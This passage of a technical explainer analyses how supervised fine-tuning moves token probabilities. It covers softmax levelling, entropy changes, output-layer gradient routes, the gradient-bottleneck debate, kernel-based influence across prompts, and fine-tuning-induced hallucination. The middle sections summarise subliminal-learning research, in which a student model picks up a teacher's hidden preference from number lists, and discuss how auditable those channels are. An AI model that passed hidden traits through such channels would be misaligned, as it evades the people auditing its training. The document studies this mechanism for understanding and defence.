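B, D and E rise and then fall. As C becomes more likely, the threshold drops below their probabilities one at a time, starting with B, the most probable of the three. By the time C reaches 0.33, all three are falling, even though A is still the most likely token at 0.45. So every competitor can be falling before the target becomes the most likely token. The increase in unlikely tokens is temporary if training keeps returning to the same position. But an SFT run usually goes over its data only a few times, so unlikely tokens could still be rising when training ends if the target was very unexpected.

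Even at the end of training, the unlikely tokens have lost much less probability than they would have under proportional rescaling. If a token's exponential starts far above $1/c$, the added $c$ dominates the reciprocal, and the exponential ends up just below $1/c$. If the exponential starts far below $1/c$, the added $c$ hardly changes it. Training therefore puts a soft ceiling of $1/c$ on the competitors' exponentials. With $c = 10$, the ceiling is 0.1, and a token with a starting probability of one in a million has nearly the same exponential as before. It becomes less likely only because $Z$ has grown from 1 to 3.27, so it keeps 31% of its original probability, compared with 6% under proportional rescaling.

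Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same formula in a model of reinforcement learning in which the options are kinds of whole answers instead of tokens. A wrong option that starts with a share $q$ of the wrong-answer probability later has a share proportional to $q/(1 + Iq)$, where $I$ grows during training. This is the reciprocal rule in another form. As $I$ goes to infinity, all the wrong options become equally likely. The match follows algebraically, because in both cases each losing option's logit is pushed down in proportion to its probability.

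The levelling comes from taking steps in the logits and isn't required by the loss itself. Rad and colleagues note that a natural-gradient method, which measures step size by the relative changes in the probabilities, would keep the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers the same. Applied to the SFT loss, this method would move the distribution straight towards the one-hot target, shrinking every other token's probability by the same factor and so preserving their ratios. Some modified losses also preserve these ratios by changing the target distribution.

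### When a step raises entropy

In principle, SFT with a one-hot target ends at zero entropy, but individual steps can increase entropy. In the example, entropy rises from 0.94 to about 1.22 as C's probability catches up with A's, then falls to 0.28 by the time $c$ reaches 10.

Wang and colleagues derive the effect of one step for reinforcement learning. With an effective step size of $\eta$, their result also holds for SFT:

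$$\Delta H \approx \eta\left(\sum_v p_v S_v - S_y\right), \qquad S_v = p_v\left(H + \log p_v\right)$$

The score $S_v$ is positive if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and negative if it is below. In the example, $e^{-H}$ is 0.39, so only A has a positive score. A step towards A lowers the entropy by 0.162$\eta$. Steps towards B, C, D and E raise it by 0.390$\eta$, 0.383$\eta$, 0.337$\eta$ and 0.283$\eta$.

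*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits the formula into the same two parts and shows that the sum $\sum_v p_v S_v$ is never negative. This sum is the covariance between the tokens' probabilities and their log-probabilities, which rise and fall together. A target with a probability below $e^{-H}$ has a negative score, so a small step towards it always raises entropy. The most likely token always has the highest score, so a small step towards it lowers entropy unless all the tokens are equally likely.

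Between these cases, entropy can rise or fall. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second token is the target. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* shows that mixing in a little of the one-hot target lowers the entropy if the target's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below. Here $e^{-H}$ is 0.27, so mixing would lower the entropy. The SFT step raises it by 0.059$\eta$, because the levelling takes more probability from the leading token than proportional rescaling would, which spreads the distribution out.

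The formula has some support from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the entropy changes they measured. In those runs, a negative advantage reverses the effect on entropy, whereas SFT only raises the target token's probability.

For text drawn from the model itself, the first-order effects cancel on average. Wang and colleagues prove this for the entropy. In the example, the model draws A 70% of the time, which contributes −0.113$\eta$ to the average entropy change, and the other four tokens together contribute +0.113$\eta$. The average push on every logit is also zero, because the one-hot targets average to exactly $p$ over the model's own draws. Whether SFT initially widens or narrows the distribution at a position therefore depends on how the examples differ from the model's own samples. Entropy tends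 to fall if the examples contain the model's most likely token more often than the model would draw it, and tends to rise at first if they contain low-probability tokens more often than the model would.

### Logits that share weights

All of this treats the logits at one position as free parameters. That is exact when the hidden state is fixed and training changes only the output matrix, a case Ren (2025) analyses in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A gradient step on one example then changes the logits at that position by the one-hot target minus the probabilities, as assumed here, with a step size equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden state.

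In a real network, training also changes the hidden state, and the same weights produce the logits at every other position. A batch contains thousands of positions, each with its own target. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that the trained token moved in the predicted direction almost every time when an update used only one position, but only about half the time in ordinary batches.

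## How the output layer passes the update to related tokens

A network computes all its logits from the same hidden state, so a change that raises one token's logit usually moves many others. If the target is "happy", a gradient step can also raise the logit of "glad", even though the entry for "glad" in the logit gradient would lower it by itself.

### Two routes to the logits

Write $w_v$ for token $v$'s row in the output matrix, so that its logit is $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. Training can change the logit by changing the row or by changing the hidden state. The chain rule gives the gradient for each:

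$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_u \left(p_u - \mathbf{1}[u = y]\right) w_u = \sum_u p_u w_u - w_y$$

On the first route, through the output matrix, every row moves along the same vector $h$. The target's row moves in the direction of $h$ and all the others move in the opposite direction. Multiplying the change in a row by $h$ gives the change in its logit:

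$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v\right)\|h\|^2$$

where $\|h\|^2$ is the squared length of the hidden state. This is the free-logit step from the previous section with a different step size, and it takes no account of what a token means.

On the second route, the hidden state moves towards the target's row and away from $\bar w = \sum_u p_u w_u$, the average of all the rows weighted by probability. Each logit then changes by

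$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, w_v \cdot (w_y - \bar w)$$

A token's own probability matters here only through its share of the average. Otherwise the change depends on the direction of the token's row, and pretraining tends to give similar rows to tokens that fit similar contexts. Subtracting the probability-weighted average of these logit changes gives the effect on log-probabilities:

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\,(w_v - \bar w) \cdot (w_y - \bar w)$$

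So the second route makes a token more likely if its row differs from the average row in roughly the same direction as the target's row does.

To first order, the total change in a logit is the sum of the changes from the two routes. This assumes that training can move the hidden state freely, a simplification that *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also makes. In a real network, the earlier layers' weights limit how the hidden state can move, so the balance between the routes depends on the architecture and the optimizer as well as on the lengths of $h$ and the rows.

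### "Happy", "glad" and "table"

This example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state of length 1, and "happy" as the target. The average row is (−0.06, 0.57), so the hidden state moves in the direction (1.06, −0.57). The changes below are in units of $\eta$.

| Token | Row | Probability | Logit, first route | Logit, second route | Logit, total | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
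| happy | (1, 0) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +1.06 | +1.86 | +0.52 |
| glad | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.15 |
| table | (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.99 | −1.69 | −0.67 |

(For these rows to produce exactly these probabilities, each logit would also need a fixed constant added to it. The constants don't affect either route.)

The first route lowers the logit of "glad" by 0.10, and the second raises it by about 0.90. The first route alone would still raise the probability of "glad" by 0.02, because "table" loses so much probability. Both routes together raise it by about six times as much.

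A token's logit can rise while its probability falls. Suppose the model already gives the target "happy" a probability of 0.7, "glad" 0.1 and "table" 0.2. The logit of "glad" rises by 0.16, but the logit of "happy" rises by 0.61, and the log-probability of "glad" falls by 0.18. Without the second route, it would have fallen by 0.26. The second route has the opposite effect on "table", whose log-probability falls by 0.84 instead of 0.36. When the target is already likely, related tokens lose probability more slowly than unrelated ones.

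The second route also changes the levelling of competitors from the previous section. For two non-target tokens,

$$\Delta \log \frac{p_v}{p_u} \approx -\eta\,(p_v - p_u)\|h\|^2 + \eta\,(w_v - w_u)\cdot(w_y - \bar w)$$

The first term still moves a good paraphrase and a nonsense token closer together. The second term favours the token whose output-layer row is more similar to the target's, usually the paraphrase.

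### Subtracting a row

The hidden state also moves away from other tokens' rows, which can produce stranger results. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by widening the gap between the log-probability of the preferred answer and that of the other. If both answers are single tokens, the softmax denominator cancels from the gap, and the hidden state moves in the direction of the preferred token's row minus the other token's row. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of every remaining token then changes by an amount proportional to the dot product of its row with that difference, plus a term that is the same for all of them.

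They trained three models this way, on one prompt at a time. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, while variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The subtraction removes much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, so the remaining direction can favour a token with the opposite meaning.

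A small SFT step can't lower its own target's probability like this, but it also subtracts a row, the average row. If a model gives almost all its probability to "Never" and the example contains "No", the average row is almost the row for "Never", and the hidden state moves in nearly the same direction as in the DPO case. The formula therefore predicts that some of the same bystander tokens would gain probability, but these experiments measured preference training and didn't test that prediction.

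### Training without the token itself

More direct evidence comes from research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output and picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025. They prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those lists came to prefer owls.

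*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed *token entanglement* as an explanation. Two tokens are entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the output layer's rows, one per token, can't all be perpendicular, and some pairs, such as those for "owl" and "087", overlap. On this account, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student model trained to write "087" also becomes more likely to write "owl".

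Zur and colleagues' best-known experiment used prompts rather than training. Telling Qwen-2.5 7B that it loves the number 23 raised its probability of naming "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals. Because the weights didn't change, the experiment doesn't test either route of the gradient. They also found that most animals' entangled numbers were more common in the lists written by the teacher that favoured that animal. This fits their account but doesn't show how those numbers affect the student.

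In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Pythia-410M, a small open model, to give a high probability to one chosen token, such as "seven". A second copy, the student, was then trained to match this teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The chosen token was left out of the loss, so the loss had no gradient with respect to that token's logit. On ordinary prompts, the student's probability for the token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.51, averaged over five teachers. When the token was "seven", the logits that rose most alongside it were those of "eight", "nine" and "six". Across the rest of the vocabulary, the rise in a token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the similarity between its output-layer row and the row for "seven".

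Freezing the output matrix, which blocks the first route, left the effect at 0.54. When the matrix was free to change, a single shift of the hidden state, multiplied by the original matrix, still accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much different tokens' logits rose. Changes to the matrix itself can therefore have contributed little.

The overlap between rows was also necessary. When Madl edited the chosen token's row to make it perpendicular to the rows of its nearest neighbours, the token's probability dropped below 0.001. Making the row perpendicular to the same number of random directions had no effect. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the nearest-neighbour edit reduced the probability from 0.54 to almost zero. The edit also shortens the row, which might lower the logit by itself, so Madl tried the reverse experiment without changing the row. Madl trained a new student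 to match the base model's probabilities plus an extra 0.4 spread over the token's neighbours, and the left-out token's probability rose to 0.13. When the extra probability went to random tokens of similar frequency instead, the left-out token stayed at 0.0002 or less.

Most of these students learned from whole distributions, whereas SFT gives the model one token per position. This difference mattered little, as students that saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 for full distributions. Madl also trained students with the ordinary next-token loss on lists of numbers written by the teacher, leaving a favourite digit out of the loss. This setup is close to real SFT, and the effect was far smaller. The digit's probability rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and editing the digit's row brought the probability back to zero.

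Leaving the token out of the loss isolates the second route, but it also removes the downward push that "eight" would get in ordinary SFT whenever "seven" was the target. The experiments show that the hidden state can raise related tokens substantially, but not how often those tokens gain overall when the downward push is included.

Madl compared OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model, with its base model and found that the tokens with the largest gains on neutral prompts included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid". Making a token's row in the output layer perpendicular to its neighbours' rows removed nearly all of its gain, while a random edit didn't. The chat model's training included more than SFT, so the gains can't all be attributed to SFT.

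### Owls and numbers

The evidence is much weaker for pairs with no obvious relation, such as "owl" and "087". A shortage of dimensions forces rows to overlap, but only slightly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.016. Large overlaps, like the one between "seven" and "eight", come from what the model has learned about how people use the words.

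*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured how well the similarity between an animal's row and a number's row predicts the prompting effect that Zur and colleagues found. The average correlation was 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the 70B version. Even the higher correlation would explain less than 4% of the variation. *Was it owl a dream*, a small study of Llama 3.2 1B whose author calls it inconclusive, raises a selection problem. A prompt about an animal shifted the logits of nearly all number tokens by a similar amount, and the supposedly entangled numbers were just the upper end of that spread.

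Training runs give another reason for doubt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the original experiment using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to some of its matrices, with their size set by a number called the *rank*. One student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 10.3% after training at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and nearly disappeared at rank 32, falling to 12.9%, when the test left out the system prompt used in training.

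In the LoRA runs, Nief and colleagues added updates to the attention and feed-forward matrices but left the output matrix unchanged, so the output matrix can't explain why the preference appears only at some ranks or with some prompts. They traced the effect to early feed-forward layers, at the positions of the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. The model still needs the output matrix to turn the preference into a word, but the overlap between the matrix's rows for an animal and a number doesn't determine whether the preference appears.

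### What the hidden state doesn't receive

The shortage of dimensions that makes rows overlap also limits what the second route can transmit. A logit gradient has one number per token, perhaps 100,000 in total, and the output matrix reduces these to one number per dimension of the hidden state, perhaps 4,000. Many different logit gradients therefore produce the same change in the hidden state.

In the three-token case, the hidden state has two dimensions and there are three logits, so one direction has to go missing. The step that would lower the loss fastest if the logits were free is (0.80, −0.10, −0.70) for "happy", "glad" and "table". It splits into two perpendicular parts:

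$$(0.80,\ -0.10,\ -0.70) = (0.41,\ 0.30,\ -0.75) + (0.39,\ -0.40,\ 0.05)$$

Only the first part moves the hidden state, and its entry for "glad" has become positive. The second part is almost entirely a push to raise "happy" and lower "glad", which a change in the hidden state can hardly do because the two tokens' rows in the output layer are so similar.

Godey and Artzi measured this loss in *Lost in Backpropagation*, using web text and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The part of the logit gradient that doesn't reach the hidden state was 95 to 99% as long as the whole gradient. The surviving part was 14 to 31% as long as the whole, rather than 1 to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the whole gradient's length. This agrees with the paper's cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient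 and the surviving part.

Losses this large are mostly due to the shape of the matrix. If its $D$ columns are independent and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the share of squared length that is kept, averaged over the one-hot vectors of all the tokens, is exactly $D/V$. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 3.2%, so the lost part has 98% of the length. In a later paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) confirm that a trained output matrix loses about as much as a random one of the same shape.

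The part of the gradient that survives does depend on the rows, and its effect is much like the second route's effect on "glad". Godey and Artzi examined this part in GPT-2 models, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." With "Wayne" as the target, it also pushed up "Rooney", "Bruce", "Robin" and "Detroit", which all have some connection with the name. With "May", it pushed up other months, but also "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". With "1907", it pushed up nearby years and apparently unrelated fragments such as "metry". In every case the target kept the largest entry. The update can therefore raise related tokens that are poor alternatives to the target, such as "Must" in place of "May" in a date.

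### Whether the compression does harm

Godey and Artzi call the output layer a gradient bottleneck and argue that it makes training much less efficient. To test this, they pretrained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same layers, with a width of 4,096, and differed only in the output matrix. Each output matrix was a product of two thinner matrices, which limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. Models with higher ranks trained faster throughout. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only about 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. After 11 billion tokens, the rank-4,096 model had an average benchmark score of 50.8, compared with 42.0 for the rank-32 model. The rank-2,048 model scored 50.5, so most of the drop in score occurred at lower ranks.

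The low-rank output matrix in this experiment compresses the gradient more, but it also restricts which sets of logits the model can produce. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a small model with 2.26 million parameters, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192. One version kept the ordinary logits and output matrix update, and reduced only the rank of the gradient passed back to the earlier layers. The other used a low-rank output matrix, as Godey and Artzi had.

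| Version | Rank | Increase in validation loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backward gradient restricted | 48 of 96 | +0.059 | 0.017 to 0.101 |
| Low-rank output matrix | 48 of 96 | +0.180 | 0.155 to 0.204 |

Restricting the gradient alone caused about a third of the damage. Each figure is the average of five runs, one of which was also used to choose the learning rates. Excluding that run, the interval for the smaller increase just includes zero, but the difference between the two versions remains clear.

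Murugan also disputes that the missing part of the gradient, $g_\perp$, is lost. It has no effect on the hidden state, but the output matrix's update uses the whole logit gradient and so includes the term $g_\perp h^\top$. In the three-token case, the part of the gradient that separates "happy" from "glad" still acts through the first route, by moving their rows of the matrix apart. When Murugan removed this term from the matrix's update in an even smaller model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than in any other test on that model.

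A second dispute concerns an artificial language in which each text is a single random symbol repeated. Godey and Artzi found that models failed to learn it once the vocabulary was large, although every symbol appeared about 300 times on average. Murugan points out that because each text repeats its symbol 64 times, each symbol appeared in only about five separate texts. In a related task where each symbol appeared 128 times, a model reached 100% accuracy when those appearances were spread across 128 texts and 26.6% when they came from two. The original failure may therefore be due more to having too few separate texts than to the output layer.

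*Copy-Paste Language Models*, published two months after Murugan's reply, has better evidence for a bottleneck. It adds a second output layer that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text, which gives the gradient another path back into the network. With this layer, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 to 2 times as fast, and predictions improved even for tokens that they didn't copy. When Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from the new layer to the rest of the network, most of the gain disappeared. Models that read single bytes, and so have a vocabulary smaller than the hidden state, didn't gain from the new layer.

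A harmful bottleneck would produce this result, but so could blocking the new layer's gradient, because that prevents the earlier layers from learning to produce the hidden states the new layer needs for pointing. Copying a single byte is also less useful than copying a word. The two 2026 papers by Godey and Artzi show that low-rank output matrices train badly at a realistic scale and that a second path helps. Murugan's experiments show that, in a tiny model, most of the harm from a low-rank matrix comes from the logits it can't produce. Nobody has yet run the backward-only test on a model with billions of parameters.

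All of these experiments concern pretraining, so applying them to SFT is an inference. The geometry carries over because SFT uses the same loss and the same output matrix, and Godey and Artzi found that the missing share stayed nearly constant over the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. The harm to training may not carry over, because Murugan's models had to learn every row from random weights, whereas SFT starts with rows that already separate most tokens. The copy-paste models scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher than ordinary ones after SFT on the Tülu 3 data, but they were already better before SFT.

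In SFT with LoRA, the missing part, $g_\perp$, may really be lost. If the output matrix is frozen, as in Nief and colleagues' LoRA runs, $g_\perp$ can't update it and so trains nothing at that position. The model can still learn to prefer "happy" to "glad", but only by moving the hidden state along the small difference between their rows in the output matrix. Any such move also shifts the logit of every other token whose row has a component in that direction.

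## How training on one position changes other positions and prompts

A network uses the same weights at every position of every text, so an update that makes "Paris" more likely after one question also changes the predictions after other questions. The size of the change after another question depends on how similarly the network processes the two questions.

### Three factors

A token's *context* is everything the model reads before predicting it, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. Ren and Sutherland follow a single training step at context $u$ through the network to derive how it changes the probabilities at any other context $o$.

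Let $g_u$ be the logit gradient at $u$, and let $J_u$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits at $u$, with one row per token and one column per weight. The step changes the weights by $-\eta J_u^\top g_u$. Multiplying this by $J_o$ gives the change in the logits at $o$. The softmax at $o$ then turns logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the probabilities at $o$. For a small step, the result is

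$$\Delta \log p_o \approx -\eta\, N_o K_{ou}\, g_u, \qquad K_{ou} = J_o J_u^\top, \qquad N_o = I - \mathbf{1} p_o^\top$$

In a later thesis, Ren calls the three factors normalization ($N_o$), similarity ($K_{ou}$) and prediction gap ($g_u$).

The prediction gap contains the pushes on the logits at the trained context, which are up for the target and down for every other token. The similarity, called the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, determines how those pushes affect the other context. It is a matrix with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the dot product of the gradient of one token's logit at $o$ and the gradient of the same or another token's logit at $u$. If both logits depend on the weights in much the same way, the entry is large and positive, and a push on one moves the other in the same direction. If they depend on different weights, the entry is close to zero.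 A negative entry reverses the push. The normalization keeps the probabilities at $o$ adding up to 1.

If training changes only the output matrix, the similarity reduces to a single number. Each token's row moves along the hidden state $h_u$, so its logit at $o$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v\right) h_u \cdot h_o$$

where $p_v$ is the token's probability at $u$. When the two contexts are the same, the dot product is $\|h\|^2$, as in the previous section. In a full network, the similarity also includes the changes to the hidden state, which can raise "glad" along with "happy".

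In the five-token example with C as the target, suppose that each token's logit moves half as far at another context as it does at the trained one. The last three columns are in units of $\eta$.

| Token | Probability at trained context | Probability at other context | Change in logit there | Change in log-probability there | Change in probability there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.350 | −0.256 | −0.051 |
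| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.075 | +0.019 | +0.011 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.450 | +0.544 | +0.027 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.020 | +0.074 | +0.004 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.005 | +0.089 | +0.009 |

A loses nearly twice as much probability as C gains. Training pushes A down strongly because the model gave it a high probability at the trained context, and this push also affects the other context, whether or not A is a good continuation there. B is the most likely token at the other context, but it gets only a small push because it was unlikely at the trained one.

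For a whole answer, the effects of its positions add up. The change at position $m$ of any other text is

$$\Delta \log p_m \approx -\eta\, N_m \sum_l K_{ml}\, g_l$$

where $l$ runs over the positions of the trained answer. Each context includes the answer so far, so the formula also covers two different answers to the same prompt. It assumes plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the similarity would also have to include the optimizer's rescaling of each weight's step.

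### What has to stay stable

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. To explain whole training curves, Ren and Sutherland assume that an example's *relative* influence on other texts stays roughly stable. If training on it affects one text more than another early on, it should still do so later. The similarities can all grow or shrink, as long as their order mostly holds. This is weaker than the common theoretical assumption that the kernel doesn't change at all.

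They checked it directly on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The kernel's overall size changed a lot over 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), but the ranking of how strongly the digits influenced each other stayed fairly stable after about the first 30. Fours and nines, which look alike, influenced each other strongly.

A language model's full kernel is too large to compute, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives it ten billion entries for every pair of positions. Ren and Sutherland divided the measured change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the kernel's size. The bounds for different kinds of answer stayed in a fairly stable order during fine-tuning. This only weakly supports the theory, because the bound is calculated from the same log-probabilities that the theory is supposed to explain. The bound also measures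 only the size of the influence, not its direction.

### Following fourteen kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, all small and old by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from 5,000 examples in one of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of answer and measured the log-probability of each after every 25 updates.

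| Answer to the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The trained answer | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of it | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The dataset's less preferred answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An answer to a question outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The trained answer with its words in random order | Falls throughout |
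| The trained answer to a different training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

Ren and Sutherland explain these curves by two pressures. Training on an answer pushes up the probability of answers that the network treats as similar. It also pushes down every answer except the trained one, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The trained answer gets the upward push directly, and rephrasings get a weaker one that at first outweighs the downward push. Scrambled words get almost no upward push, so their probability only falls. An answer to another training question gets a second upward push whenever its own example comes up, which is enough to keep its probability rising.

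Ren and Sutherland's explanation doesn't fully account for why the probabilities of the rephrasings start to fall after rising. They attribute the fall to the logit gradient, which shrinks as the trained answer becomes more likely and so weakens the upward pressure on the rephrasings. But the downward pressure comes from the same gradient. Halving every entry in the gradient would halve both pressures and couldn't turn a rise into a fall, so the direction of the update must change as well.

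One plausible reason is the order in which the model learns tokens. A rephrasing shares some tokens with the trained answer, such as common words, punctuation and habitual openings. Training on these shared tokens raises the rephrasing's probability, while training on the tokens that differ lowers it. If the model learns the shared tokens first, their gradients shrink first, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the tokens that differ.

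A probability can also rise and then fall at a single position without any similarity between tokens, when the target starts out unlikely. But that effect would initially raise the probability of scrambled words too, and their probability fell from the start, so it can't explain all the curves.

The explanation for scrambled words also needs correcting, because the formula would give no change at all if the similarity were zero. The push-down must therefore depend on the similarity too. Ren and Sutherland's own lower bounds also suggest this, since training on ordinary English had a large negative influence on scrambled text, especially late in training. A scrambled answer probably becomes less likely because its contexts are similar enough to the trained ones to receive the update, which raises the probability of tokens other than those in the answer.

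Texts can be similar to the network without being similar in meaning. For example, training on one ChatGPT text strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT texts, even ones with different meanings. Training on a ChatGPT rephrasing raised the probabilities of other ChatGPT texts more than that of the original answer. Rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning also usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning but changed the wording.

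Running DPO after SFT gave a very different picture, in which almost every answer they tracked became less likely, an effect of negative updates.

### Borrowed answers and hallucination

The last curve in the table shows that, as training goes on, the model assigns a higher probability to the answer to one training question when it is prompted with another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one cause of hallucination, because the model may answer question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B.

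The measurement doesn't show that models actually answer one question with the memorised answer to another. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. Once it has memorised the answer to question B, the first half of that answer makes the second half easy to predict, whatever the prompt. The answer's log-probability can therefore rise a great deal even if the model is no more likely to start that answer when asked a different question, and in use it would have to start the answer itself.

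In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. During training, its accuracy on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning first rose to 93% as it learned the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on facts the model already knew, accuracy ended at 96%.

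So training on thousands of answers to other questions isn't enough to cause the errors. This agrees with the three-factor formula. The model already gives a high probability to an answer it knows, so the prediction gap is small. New facts have large gaps and produce large updates.

Kaplan and colleagues then varied how closely new place names resembled real ones. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, training on the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the identifiers.

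They also created intermediate cases by mixing identifier tokens into some of the names. For each kind of name, they measured how similar the base model's hidden states were to its hidden states for real cities.

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy after 10,000 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two identifier tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 |
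| Name with one identifier token | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name made from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage follows the similarity that existed before fine-tuning, which is strong support for the general mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, a country's logit for Milan changes by

$$\eta\; w_v \cdot (w_y - \bar w)\;\; k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

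Here $v$ is the country, $y$ is Greece, $\bar w$ is the average output row, and each $k$ is the network's internal vector for a place. The part with the output rows is the change the previous section derived for a moving hidden state. The overlap between the two places' vectors determines how much of that change reaches Milan. The derivation holds the $k$ vectors fixed, but in training the hidden states for real places drifted by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the new names resembled real ones, and by 0.05 when they were identifiers.

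These results support a narrower version of the hallucination account. Ren and Sutherland suggested that a model may borrow from an *unrelated* question in the training set, but Kaplan and colleagues found the damage concentrated among questions about similar things. Their accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers by cause, so they don't show how often the model answered "Greece" because of Bergadena in particular.

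The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, although it was higher partway through.

### Interference within a batch

A real update combines thousands of positions, and each affects the others. This is why, when Zhang and colleagues trained a model by on-policy distillation with full batches, token probabilities moved in their intended direction only about half the time. The share stayed close to half regardless of the token's advantage or probability.

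Write $d_i$ for the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability of the token trained at position $i$, and $a_i$ for its advantage. One step changes that log-probability by approximately

$$\eta\, a_i \|d_i\|^2 + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, d_i \cdot d_j$$

The first term is the token's own effect, which always has the intended sign. The sum contains the effects of all the other positions, and it can be larger and have the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of formula in real language models by comparing predicted with measured changes after a single step, and found a close match. They also removed positions from the batch one at a time. For the strongest fifth of the interactions, the effect of removing a position had a correlation of 0.94 with the prediction.

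A few positions can account for much of the interference. Among 200 positions selected from a batch at training step 100, one end-of-text token had 32% of the total influence on other positions. The student model and the teacher ended their answers with different markers, which gave this token an advantage of −22.5. End markers don't always have this much influence. At step 10, one had only 2.8%, while a fragment of Arabic text had 57%. At step 50, the largest share was 12%.

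In SFT, every advantage is 1, but interference still occurs. Suppose a batch contains two examples with the same context and the usual five probabilities, one with target C and the other with target A. If the logits can move freely and the two losses are added, the log-probabilities change as follows, in units of $\eta$:

| Target | Own push | Effect of the other example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
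| C | +1.324 | −0.276 | +1.048 |
| A | +0.124 | −0.276 | −0.152 |

A becomes less likely even though it is one of the two targets, but the total change over both examples is still positive. For any SFT batch, the changes over all positions add up to $\eta \|\sum_i d_i\|^2$, which can't be negative, so a small enough plain gradient step always lowers the batch's total loss unless the gradients cancel completely.

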